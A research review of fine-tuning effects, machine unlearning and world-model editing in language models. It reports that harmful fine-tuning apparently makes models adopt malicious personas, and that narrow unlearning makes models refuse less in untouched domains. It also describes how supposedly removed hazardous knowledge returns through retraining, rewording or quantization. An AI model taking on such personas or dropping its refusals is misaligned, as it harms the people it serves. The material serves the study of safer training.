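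The source of these personas in pre-training is still unclear. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models malicious, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that four models pre-trained on different selections of text, including one with filtered data, all became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning. Perhaps any large body of writing contains enough bad characters for a model to learn these personas.

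### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning also affects how a model processes text unrelated to the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts through SDF, and six had been trained on bad advice. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and computed the average difference in activations, δ, at each of the first five tokens.

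A method called Patchscope turned these averages into words by inserting each one into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever the inserted vector stands for. For a model trained on false baking instructions, the top words included "Culinary", even though the web texts were not about food. Steering with δ made the models write text like their training data.

A language model that had these results and could ask each fine-tuned model five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the models. Without the results, it did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

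The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by activating "baking" all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values. As expected, this worsened predictions of the training documents. It also improved predictions of ordinary text in two of the three models.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. When the data had as many web pages as synthetic documents, as in Slocum and colleagues' SDF recipe, the language model could no longer reliably identify the subject. The mixing also weakened belief in the false claims in some models, especially a Llama with 1 billion weights. Broad training on conversations left little or no trace, so the personas and other effects found in narrowly trained models may be stronger than anything ordinary post-training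 produces.

These traces look like reuse, since the model seems to activate an old topic in the wrong places. But Patchscope can only translate a vector into words the model already has, so a new concept with no word of its own would come out as the nearest existing words.

### Features found only after training

Crosscoders seem better suited to finding new concepts, because they learn their features from both models together. Early work with them found many "chat-only" features, which appeared in a chat model but not in the model it was fine-tuned from. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method can create such features.

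The original crosscoder charges each feature a penalty:

f × (length of original direction + length of chat direction)

If a feature matters only a little in the original model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero, which makes the feature look new. The penalty also doesn't favour shared features. Suppose both models represent a concept with a direction of length 2, and the feature's activation is f. The penalty for one shared feature is f × (2 + 2) = 4f, and the penalty for two separate features, one for each model, is also 2f + 2f = 4f. The crosscoder can therefore split one shared concept into two features, as if fine-tuning had removed one concept and added another.

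To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly new feature explained the original model's activations. They compared Google's 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 before and after chat training. The original crosscoder had classified 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them were also present in the model before chat training.

They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features instead of penalizing length. Most of its chat-only features passed the test. Some activate on requests the model should refuse, others on false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings.

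These features also affected behaviour. The researchers took activations from the original model, added some of the features, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens measured, adding the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 features closed 50 percent of the gap between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, while adding the other half closed 6 percent. This is the best evidence here that training can add something new, at least when it is as broad as chat training.

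A chat-only feature isn't necessarily a new concept, because, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that now responds to different text. For example, the original model could surely recognise a false statement, and chat training may have taught it to do so whenever a user makes one. About 40 percent of the chat-only features respond mostly to the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, which is consistent with old concepts responding to new text.

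Standard crosscoders can also make the opposite error and miss features that narrow fine-tuning changed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes another version for this case. The number of new features found, whether small or large, may therefore depend more on the tool than on the model.

### When new features can form

Fine-tuning can in principle create new features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves this for a simple two-layer network. Under its training scheme, the network learns one feature that was absent from pre-training and keeps all its old ones. The number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to d, the size of the input. A network trained from scratch needs more examples as the number of features grows, because it has to learn the old ones too. In this case, fine-tuning both reuses old features and builds a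 new one, and the reuse reduces the number of examples needed.

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion in another simplified setting. If pre-training includes some of the post-training data, the network forms specialised features that post-training can then use. Otherwise, post-training can only distort features that also support general abilities, which makes those abilities worse.

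The two theorems rest on different assumptions, and neither establishes how much data a large language model would need. Experiments do support the idea that early exposure matters. Jain and colleagues' models learned to count b properly only when b had been common enough in pre-training or when the fine-tuning was strong and varied enough. Nutter and colleagues found that SDF did less harm to a model's sense of what is real when it came before post-training, perhaps because the model could still accommodate the new material.

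### What reuse means for revising a concept

Reuse makes some revisions easy. A model that already has the concepts of an orbit, a round body and a cleared neighbourhood may need only a new combination of them to represent a dwarf planet. When an existing concept fits the training data well, the change can also spread far beyond the examples, as the persona results show. Developers don't get to choose which concept that will be, so training intended to teach a model about code may instead strengthen a persona.

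A revision is harder when the model has no suitable concept, because training may only add a wrapper around the nearest old one. After fine-tuning on ConceptEdit's definitions, LLaMA recited the new definitions but still classified things by the old ones, which fits this pattern.

Heat and temperature would be especially prone to this. In most everyday examples they rise together, much as the number of b's followed the number of a's. A model with a single "degree of heat" could answer nearly all such examples correctly by adjusting that one quantity. The training data would need many cases in which heat and temperature do not vary together, like the earlier examples of mercury and the two cups of water, and the test would need different cases of the same kind. Even if the model passed, it might still have the old concept and return to using it after a little more training.

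## Can a concept be removed from a model?

If a model goes back to an old concept after a little more training, it never lost that concept. It is therefore harder to show that a concept has been removed than to show that the model's answers have changed. Researchers call methods for removal machine unlearning. Developers attempt it because European privacy law gives people a right to have personal data erased, authors object to models that reproduce their books, and some knowledge of biology or computer security could help someone do serious harm.

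Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of anthrax. One aim is to stop the model from answering questions about anthrax. A stricter aim is to make the concept unreadable in its activations, and the strictest is to remove the knowledge from its weights. A model can stop answering while its activations still carry the answer, and an intervention can remove the concept from the activations each time the model runs without changing any weights.

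Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers overuse the word "unlearning" by applying it to all of these. They would keep it for the original problem, which starts from a list of training examples, the forget set. Unlearning succeeds if the result can't be told apart, at least approximately, from a model trained from scratch without those examples:

unlearn(model trained on everything, forget set) ≈ model trained on everything except the forget set

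Many requests don't fit this definition. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Yoon and colleagues see that as a question of policy, which can't be answered from any training set. A concept such as anthrax is a hard case for the same reason. It draws on ideas about bacteria, spores and toxins from many harmless texts, so nobody can say exactly which examples the model learned it from.

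### Lowering the probability of an answer

Ordinary training lowers −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, does the reverse on the forget set, so it lowers log P. Because log P has no lower limit, the training never finishes. In a simple classifier, each step pushes the answer's score down with a strength proportional to 1 − P, so the method pushes hardest on answers the model has already stopped giving. This factor is 0.1 when P = 0.9 and 0.999 when P = 0.001.

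Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that this quickly ruins a language model. Its general ability drops to zero and it writes gibberish, an outcome they call catastrophic collapse. Their alternative, NPO, comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected answers, and treats the forget set as a collection of them. It minimises

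(2/β) log(1 + (P/P₀)^β)

where P₀ is the probability the original model gave to the answer and β is a positive setting. The resulting push equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by

w = 2P^β / (P^β + P₀^β)

With β = 1, the weight w is 1 at the start, when P equals P₀. It falls to 0.18 when P is a tenth of P₀ and to 0.002 when P is a thousandth, so the push weakens as the answer becomes less likely. If β is close to zero, w stays close to 1 for much longer and NPO approaches gradient ascent. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

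Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark built from biographies of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the biographies, then try to make it forget some of them. Because the authors don't exist, a model fine-tuned only on the other biographies serves as the standard for perfect forgetting. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the two models' answers, and a value above 0.05 counts as success. When Llama 2 (7 billion weights) had to forget 10 percent of the authors, NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining data was the only method that passed while largely preserving the model's general ability. The ordinary training also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it helps the model keep the form of an answer while losing the facts, so that it gives fluent wrong answers, as a model that had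 never read about the author would.

A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference between the models, not that they are the same. The result also doesn't carry over reliably. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran NPO on Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) in *TULIP*, and its forget quality was 0.81 for 1 percent of the authors, 0.24 for 5 percent and 0.00 for 10 percent. They were promoting a rival method and may have tuned NPO less carefully than its inventors did.

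Kim and colleagues also tested where in a model an answer forms. They ran the same text through a model trained on all the TOFU authors and one trained without the authors to be forgotten. The second model predicted 61 percent of the words in the answers about those authors, probably mostly words that could be guessed from the sentence so far. The researchers then copied a single activation vector from the first model into the second and let the second finish the computation. Its accuracy rose to 100 percent. This would be trivial near the last layer, where the vector is almost the output, but for many words the copied vector was enough at a much earlier layer, which varied widely from word to word. Layers that were never trained on these authors can thus turn the vector into the right answer. Unlearning that disrupts only this last stage would leave the stored fact intact.

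### Erasing a concept from the activations

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) is the best-understood way to make a concept unreadable. It changes activations as the model runs and guarantees that no linear classifier trained on them can predict the concept better than a constant guess.

The guarantee holds when every group has the same average activation. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum, so its average score for a group equals its score at the group's average activation. The classifier therefore gives every group the same average score, and a convex loss, such as the usual cross-entropy, can get no lower than it would with a constant guess. The LEACE paper also proves the converse, that if no linear classifier can get a lower loss than a constant guess, all the groups must have the same average activation.

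Many changes would make the averages equal, and LEACE finds the smallest. For an activation x with overall average μ, the new activation is

x' = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula first centres x. W then rescales it so that the data vary equally in all directions, and P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept. W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x. For a concept with two values, such as male and female, LEACE removes at most one direction.

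A small example shows why LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose a model has two neurons whose activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for living things, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for non-living things. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. But the product of the two activations is 1 for every living thing and −1 for everything else, and the non-linear MLP in a later layer could learn to compute it.

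*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even for linear readers, the guarantee covers only average loss, not how well a score ranks examples. Suppose nine in ten members of one group score 1 and the tenth scores −9, while nine in ten members of the other group score −1 and the tenth scores 9. Both groups average zero, but a randomly chosen member of the first scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the second 81 percent of the time.

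In practice, LEACE is precise. On short biographies encoded by the language model BERT, it reduced a classifier's ability to tell men from women to chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The gap between women and men in how often the profession classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers trained a new classifier on the erased data. LEACE makes the overall averages for men and women equal, but the two groups can still differ within each profession.

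The LEACE paper also erases concepts from every layer of a model, starting with the first, so that later layers can't read the concept from earlier ones. Erasing part-of-speech information from LLaMA (7 billion weights) raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions had no effect. LLaMA therefore relies heavily on this information in linear form. In BERT, erasing it did the most harm at layer 11, although probes detected it best in earlier layers. A good probe score therefore didn't show where the model used the information.

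None of this changes the weights, so the model computes the concept again as soon as the erasure stops. Developers could build the erasure into training, but the paper leaves open whether a network would then learn to encode the concept non-linearly. It also conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every non-linear reader without destroying other information.

### Steering activations to a random vector

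RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes both weights and activations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it along with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. RMU needs a forget set of texts on the hazardous subject and a retain set of ordinary texts. Before training, a program picks a random direction u of length 1 and keeps it fixed. It then fine-tunes a few neighbouring layers to minimise

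‖h(forget) − cu‖² + α‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

averaged over the tokens of each set. Here h is the activation at a chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀ is the activation of the original model at the same layer. The first term pulls the activations for hazardous text towards one vector, cu, whose length c is usually large. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were, and α sets the balance.

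If the first term succeeds, a sentence about one pathogen and a sentence about another reach the next layer as nearly the same vector, so the later layers can't recover what the text is about. Those layers have also never processed such a vector, and the output tends to be nonsense. In Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, Li and colleagues reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent.

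RMU doesn't change the layers after the chosen one, so anything those layers contribute to an answer about pathogens is still in their weights. Yoon and colleagues therefore class the method as obfuscation. Low scores on WMDP also don't establish unlearning by their definition, because the benchmark provides no retrained model for comparison, and a model that had never read about bioweapons would not answer in gibberish.

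### Testing removal by relearning

A relearning test retrains the model briefly after unlearning and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns. Any model can learn a fact that the retraining teaches it, so Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, divide the removed facts into two groups that give no clues to each other, such as the dates of unrelated events. They retrain the model on one group and test it on the other. A model that had lost the facts might learn the format of the questions, but it could not work out one event's date from another's.

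On facts learned in pre-training, this recovered 88 percent of the models' accuracy before unlearning. A model that had answered 80 percent of the questions correctly, for example, would return to about 70 percent without seeing any of those answers again. The tested methods had mostly made the facts harder to retrieve.

Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning looks more robust when the model learned the facts in an extra round of fine-tuning instead of in pre-training. That is a problem for benchmarks like TOFU, in which a model learns invented facts shortly before unlearning begins. A developer worried about hazardous biology wants to remove knowledge the model learned from many texts over a long period, and success on TOFU may be weak evidence that a method can do this.

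In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned the neurons most strongly tied to a concept, such as the names of places, from small language models and then retrained the models. Performance recovered quickly. The concept reappeared in other neurons, especially ones that already responded to similar meanings, and more advanced concepts moved to earlier layers. This shows that a model can easily rebuild a concept when related ones remain. Because the retraining data contained the removed concept, unlike the data in Deeb and Roger's test, the recovery doesn't show that the concept had survived pruning.

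*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar point by Fazl Barez and others, that a model may rebuild a removed capability from harmless pieces of knowledge, so a clean removal would have to remove those pieces too. For the anthrax example, that would mean removing much of ordinary microbiology.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compares models' activations before unlearning, after unlearning, and after a little retraining. It classifies the outcomes by whether the forgetting can be reversed and whether the model's other abilities collapse. Many models that appeared to have forgotten something returned to their original behaviour after minimal fine-tuning. It was very hard to make a model forget something permanently without damaging its other abilities.

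Knowledge can also return without retraining. Yoon and colleagues list rewording a question, asking it in another language, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, as changes that can bring it back. Quantization adds no information, so anything that returns after it must still have been in the weights. If unlearning moves a weight only slightly, rounding may move it back.

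A larger change to the weights should be harder to undo, but it also does more damage. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) describe this trade-off in *FIT to Forget* for companies that receive removal requests one after another. When they used gradient ascent on Llama 3 (8 billion weights), a single removal did little harm, but after 25 in a row, accuracy had dropped sharply both on what the model was meant to forget and on what it was meant to keep. They attribute this partly to overlap between the requests, since each one lowers the probability of many of the same common words.

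### How far the damage spreads

Most studies measure damage with a general exam such as MMLU, which has little to do with the removed subject. RippleBench measures it at every distance from the target. Rinberg and colleagues first define the loss for one concept as the model's accuracy before unlearning minus its accuracy afterwards:

loss(c') = accuracy before(c') − accuracy after(c')

The ripple effect at distance x is the average loss over all concepts c' at that distance from the target c:

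R(x) = average of loss(c') over all c' with distance(c, c') = x

Suppose two concepts lie at distance 5 from the target. If accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent on one and from 70 to 65 percent on the other, the average drop, R(5), is 12.5 points. Plotting R against distance x gives a ripple curve. A developer who wants to remove a whole subject wants the curve to be high near the target and fall to zero further out.

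To build the test, a program turned the WMDP biology questions into 584 topics and found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each. A language model then wrote 352,961 questions from the articles. The researchers measured distance either by how similar two articles' vectors are or by an article's place in the ranking. For influenza B, the ten closest articles cover topics such as influenza A, those ranked 100 to 250 cover the wider biology of viruses, and those beyond 500 are unrelated. Human judges mostly agreed with the ranking when one topic was close and the other distant, but agreed no more often than chance when both were distant.

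Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. All eight reduced accuracy most near the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance from it. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, accuracy recovered smoothly. With gradient difference, a form of gradient ascent that also trains on data to keep, accuracy dropped steeply and stayed low at every distance. The same happened with TAR, which is designed to resist later retraining. Earlier tests with MMLU had found minimal losses from these methods.

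The curves also looked much the same in different models, so they seem to depend mainly on the method. The evidence is good for ELM, which the researchers ran on four model families, but weaker for RMU, which they ran on only two.

Rinberg and colleagues found that models did far worse on the original WMDP questions than on questions about the most closely related topics. They conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings and barely affect the underlying concepts. That fits the relearning results, but some of the gap may come from the test itself. The right answer is B or C for 82 percent of the RippleBench questions. A damaged model that always chose C would score 44 percent on RippleBench, compared with about 25 percent on a test with evenly spread answers. The gap also shrinks a good deal when the researchers measure distance by similarity instead of rank.

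After unlearning, a model can also fail at unrelated tasks, but only when the prompt touches on the removed subject. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, asked models which pigment makes plants green. After RMU, the model correctly answered chlorophyll, but it produced "This is a saaaa" when the question followed a preface with words such as "biosecurity". The table gives accuracy on MMLU questions after three kinds of unlearning. RMU-LAT adds training meant to make RMU harder to circumvent.

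| MMLU questions | RMU | RMU-LAT | RA² |
|---|---|---|---|
| As usual | 56.4% | 57.5% | 56.6% |
| With some hazardous-subject content mixed in | 51.5% | 46.5% | 55.7% |
| After a WMDP question | 29.4% | 24.6% | 43.0% |

When a WMDP question came first, a model treated with RMU did only slightly better than guessing on questions it could otherwise answer. This is expected from the first term of RMU's formula, which sends any text that resembles the forget set to a vector the later layers can't use. RA² instead steers such text towards the nearest activations of ordinary text. It does much better but still loses more than 13 points after a WMDP question. In both methods, the unwanted effect spreads along the same shared directions as the damage from edits.

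Unlearning in one subject can even change a model's behaviour in another. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training two models, each with 7 billion weights, to stop refusing requests in a single domain. Both then refused less often in some domains the training had never covered, such as requests for biased content. Adding a small amount of data from the affected domains largely restored the refusals there. As with the models trained on insecure code, training on a narrow subject had changed something the model uses widely. Because the experiment removed a behaviour instead of knowledge, it doesn't show that removing facts about pathogens would make a model less careful elsewhere, but MMLU would not detect such a change.

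### Keeping the knowledge out

If knowledge is this hard to remove from a model, developers may do better to stop the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered documents related to biological threats out of the pre-training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then retrained the models for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining for far longer than models with safeguards added after training.

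This test is much harder than Deeb and Roger's because it supplies the missing knowledge directly, and it is the best evidence here that a model can really lack a body of knowledge. Filtering is inexpensive only for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. For an existing model, it means repeating all of pre-training. The developer must also decide in advance what to leave out and recognise it in an enormous collection of text. The filtered models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, because they had enough general biology to understand it. A more capable model might also work out more of the missing material by itself.

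Gradient routing keeps the training data and controls where the model stores what it learns. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) label some training examples and block part of the gradient for each, so that these examples change only a chosen region of the network. They delete that region after training. In one experiment, they trained a small model on children's stories and routed the stories about forests to the region they later deleted.

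Gradient routing can work even when the labels cover only some of the relevant examples. Once a region of the model has begun to handle a subject, unlabelled examples on that subject tend to activate it too, and the model keeps learning about the subject there. This is an advantage over filtering, which lets through every document it fails to recognise. But like filtering, gradient routing has to begin before the model has learned the subject, and deleting the region may remove useful abilities that ended up in it. Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than those in use.

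Distillation can be used on a model that already exists. It trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the old one, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested an ideal case by training a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never had it. Even when the outputs matched closely, a little retraining brought the knowledge back. They then used an unlearned model as the teacher for a student with random starting weights. The student learned the teacher's behaviour but not its hidden knowledge, because that knowledge didn't show in the outputs.

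The first of these results is a problem for Yoon and colleagues' definition, which lets a researcher compare the unlearned model with the retrained one by their behaviour alone. Two models can agree on ordinary prompts and still differ greatly in how fast they relearn the concept. Researchers should therefore also train both models on the concept and compare how fast they learn it.

Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues developed a version called UNDO that takes less. It adds random noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights, then trains the damaged copy to reproduce the undamaged model's outputs. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the copy then needs more training to recover its other abilities. At the strongest setting, on artificial language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on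 perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 percent of the computation that retraining required and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pre-training data.

UNDO greatly reduces the labeling needed, but for a leading model, 60 percent of the training compute would still be an enormous amount to use for removing one subject. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, which is closer to real use. Since the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, it will also learn any hazardous knowledge the teacher still expresses.

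### When suppression is enough

Yoon and colleagues don't object to suppression, but they want researchers to call it suppression and to test whether it achieves its purpose. A company that offers a model only through its own website controls the weights, so its users can't retrain the model. If the company wants the model to stop discussing a subject, refusals and output filters may be enough, as long as they still work when users reword or translate their questions. Suppression takes few resources, and the company can withdraw it if the rule changes or turns out to block harmless questions.

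The case is weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download, because a user can retrain it in private. It is also weaker when a law requires a company to remove the influence of certain data. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who trained a model on a mathematical reasoning dataset without the right to use it. The developer could block the model from answering the questions in that dataset, and a test on those questions would suggest the removal had worked. But the model might still solve other problems with a skill it learned from the same data.

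Removing a concept from the weights can also be insufficient. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that current systems also keep information in document collections, caches and records of earlier conversations. A fact removed from the weights can come back from any of these, and an agent can act on it without stating it. They would accept a claim of removal only for the parts of a system that someone has tested, and only as long as later tests confirm it. If a model can search the web, controlling what the search returns may matter as much as what its weights contain.

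## Can the structure of a world model be changed?

Unlearning takes knowledge out of a model. A developer might instead want a model to keep its knowledge of a subject but predict differently how things behave. That means changing its world model, which works like a function f:

next state = f(current state, action)

In chess, the state is where the pieces stand, and f contains the rules for how they move. Putting a bishop on another square changes only the state, while letting bishops jump like knights changes f, and with it what can happen from almost every position. Moving the Space Needle to Paris is like moving the bishop. Changing the rules is closer to restructuring, because it alters the connections among many things at once.

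### Flipping a disc in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data was only lists of moves, such as "E6", with no board and no rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version with one of the four possible opening moves left out of its training data did almost as well (0.02 percent).

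Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 percent of the time in every layer, but small non-linear probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time in the best layer.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong concept, a disc's colour. Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and these roles swap every turn. Suppose one number is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1, and a linear probe can't compute that product because it only takes weighted sums. When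 Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, accuracy rose from about 75 to 99.6 percent.

To test whether the model uses this board, both teams changed it while the model was running. Li and colleagues chose one disc and adjusted the activations x by gradient descent until their probe reported the other colour:

x' = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's error measured against the altered board, and α sets the size of each step. They made the change at the latest move, in the fourth layer and every later one. Later layers can still recover the original board from earlier activations and partly undo a change made only once. Nanda and colleagues needed only to add a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction.

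If the altered board allowed ten legal moves, the researchers took the model's ten most probable moves and counted each illegal move among them, and each legal move missing from them, as an error. Without an intervention, the predictions contained about 2.7 errors per board, because they still fitted the original position. Li and colleagues' method reduced this to 0.12 and Nanda and colleagues' to 0.10. Erasing a disc worked better, with 0.02 errors. The model therefore uses its internal representation of the board when it chooses a move. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests seven types of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reports further evidence that such models learn the board.

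### Why the rules stay the same

As with LEACE, the effect ends when the intervention does, and the model works out the original board again from the list of moves.

The interventions also depend on the rules staying the same. Li and colleagues tried them on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model had not been trained on such positions, so it must have applied something general to them. Nanda and colleagues came closer to changing a rule when they found a direction for "this disc has just been flipped". Subtracting it for one disc reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against a board on which that disc had kept its colour. But this cancels only one result of one move, and trapped discs would still change colour in the next game.

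Changing the rule permanently would require changing the weights wherever the model computes flips and legal moves, which may be in several places. Late in a game, Othello-GPT often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finishes computing the board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also has a simpler method for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. If a developer changed only the main method, the model might still follow the old rule at the end of the game.

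*MetaOthello* (2026) examines how one transformer stores two sets of rules, using small models trained on mixtures of Othello variants. The variants use the same board but differ in how discs change or which moves are legal. The models shared representations where the games agreed, rather than dividing into separate parts for each game. The representations diverged only where the rules conflicted, and diverged more at squares where conflict was more likely. This is encouraging for changing one rule while keeping the rest. However, these models learned both games together from the start, which is easier than replacing a rule that a model has already learned.

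### A new structure from the prompt

Language models can also form a new structure from text in the prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated lists of words by moving from square to neighbouring square and recording the word on each. They then gave these lists to Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and averaged the activations for each word over the most recent 50 words.

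At first, the representations reflected the words' ordinary meanings. As the list grew, they rearranged into the shape of the grid. The same happened with a ring, the kind of shape that weight edits had broken up in the small transformer. The representations of "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions in the new ring.

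Park and colleagues measured this change with the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all pairs i, j that are neighbours

Suppose "apple", "car" and "bird" form a line in that order, and their representations are the single numbers 0, 5 and 1. Counting each neighboring pair once, the energy is 25 + 16 = 41. If the representations move to 0, 1 and 2, it falls to 1 + 1 = 2. The energy would be zero if all the words shared one representation, so the measure needs a check that they remain distinct. The plots showed distinct representations, and results were similar, though noisier, after the researchers rescaled the vectors to rule out a shared representation.

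The energy reached its lowest point shortly before the model became good at predicting a permitted next word. Accuracy rose slowly and then much faster, and the faster rise took more text to begin on larger grids. If the model had only copied neighbours it had already seen, its accuracy would have followed a different curve. Park and colleagues hypothesise that the model in effect minimises the energy as it reads.

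Words that already have a strong order were harder to rearrange. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual Monday-to-Sunday ring remained in the two directions along which the activations varied most, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two. With enough text, the model still predicted the next day correctly under the new order. The prompt had added a structure without removing the old one, much as an edited fact can override an earlier fact that remains in the weights. Because the prompt changes no weights, the new ring disappears when the prompt is removed.

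### Can models use the new structure?

A person who had learned the grid could answer questions about it, such as which word lies two squares below "sand". Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a representation inert for a task if it can be read from the activations but does not affect the response.

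The researchers tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights, using walks on lines as well as grids. In one experiment, the models only had to continue the walk. They did so reliably when the walk was the start of their own answer, but struggled when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the reply. The representations matched the grid about equally well in both conditions, so worse representations can't explain the difference.

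In another experiment, adaptive world modelling, the model gets examples of a hidden rule after the walk. If the rule is "two squares down", each example pairs a word with the one two squares below it, and the model has to complete a new pair. On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40 percent right. When the rule is one square down, picking any neighbour seen in the walk would already score 33 percent.

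When the prompt listed every word with its coordinates, some models scored above 75 percent, so they could work out the rule when given the layout in words. In the original task, the grid was less clear in the activations for the example words than in those for the walk, which suggests that the models did not carry the structure over to the examples. Neither longer walks nor worked examples of the whole task helped.

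Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before answering. Some of these models did much better on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt described the layout, and they could often tell that a walk came from a four-by-four or five-by-five grid. So their difficulty seems to be recovering and using the full layout. All these systems date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

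A shape in the activations is therefore weak evidence that a model has adopted a new structure. Park and colleagues' models could use the grid to continue the walk, the task that had produced it, but Lepori and colleagues found that little of this ability carries over to another task.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could make a new structure permanent. What it produces depends on the structure that pre-training has left. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examined this with the history of astronomy in mind. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force that also accounts for much else:

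F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

The force F between two bodies depends on their masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r between them, and G is a constant.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of new orbits explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the right answer at 1 percent of the points. Its force predictions were poor, although a model that already represented the quantities in Newton's law should have needed little more than this training to combine them.

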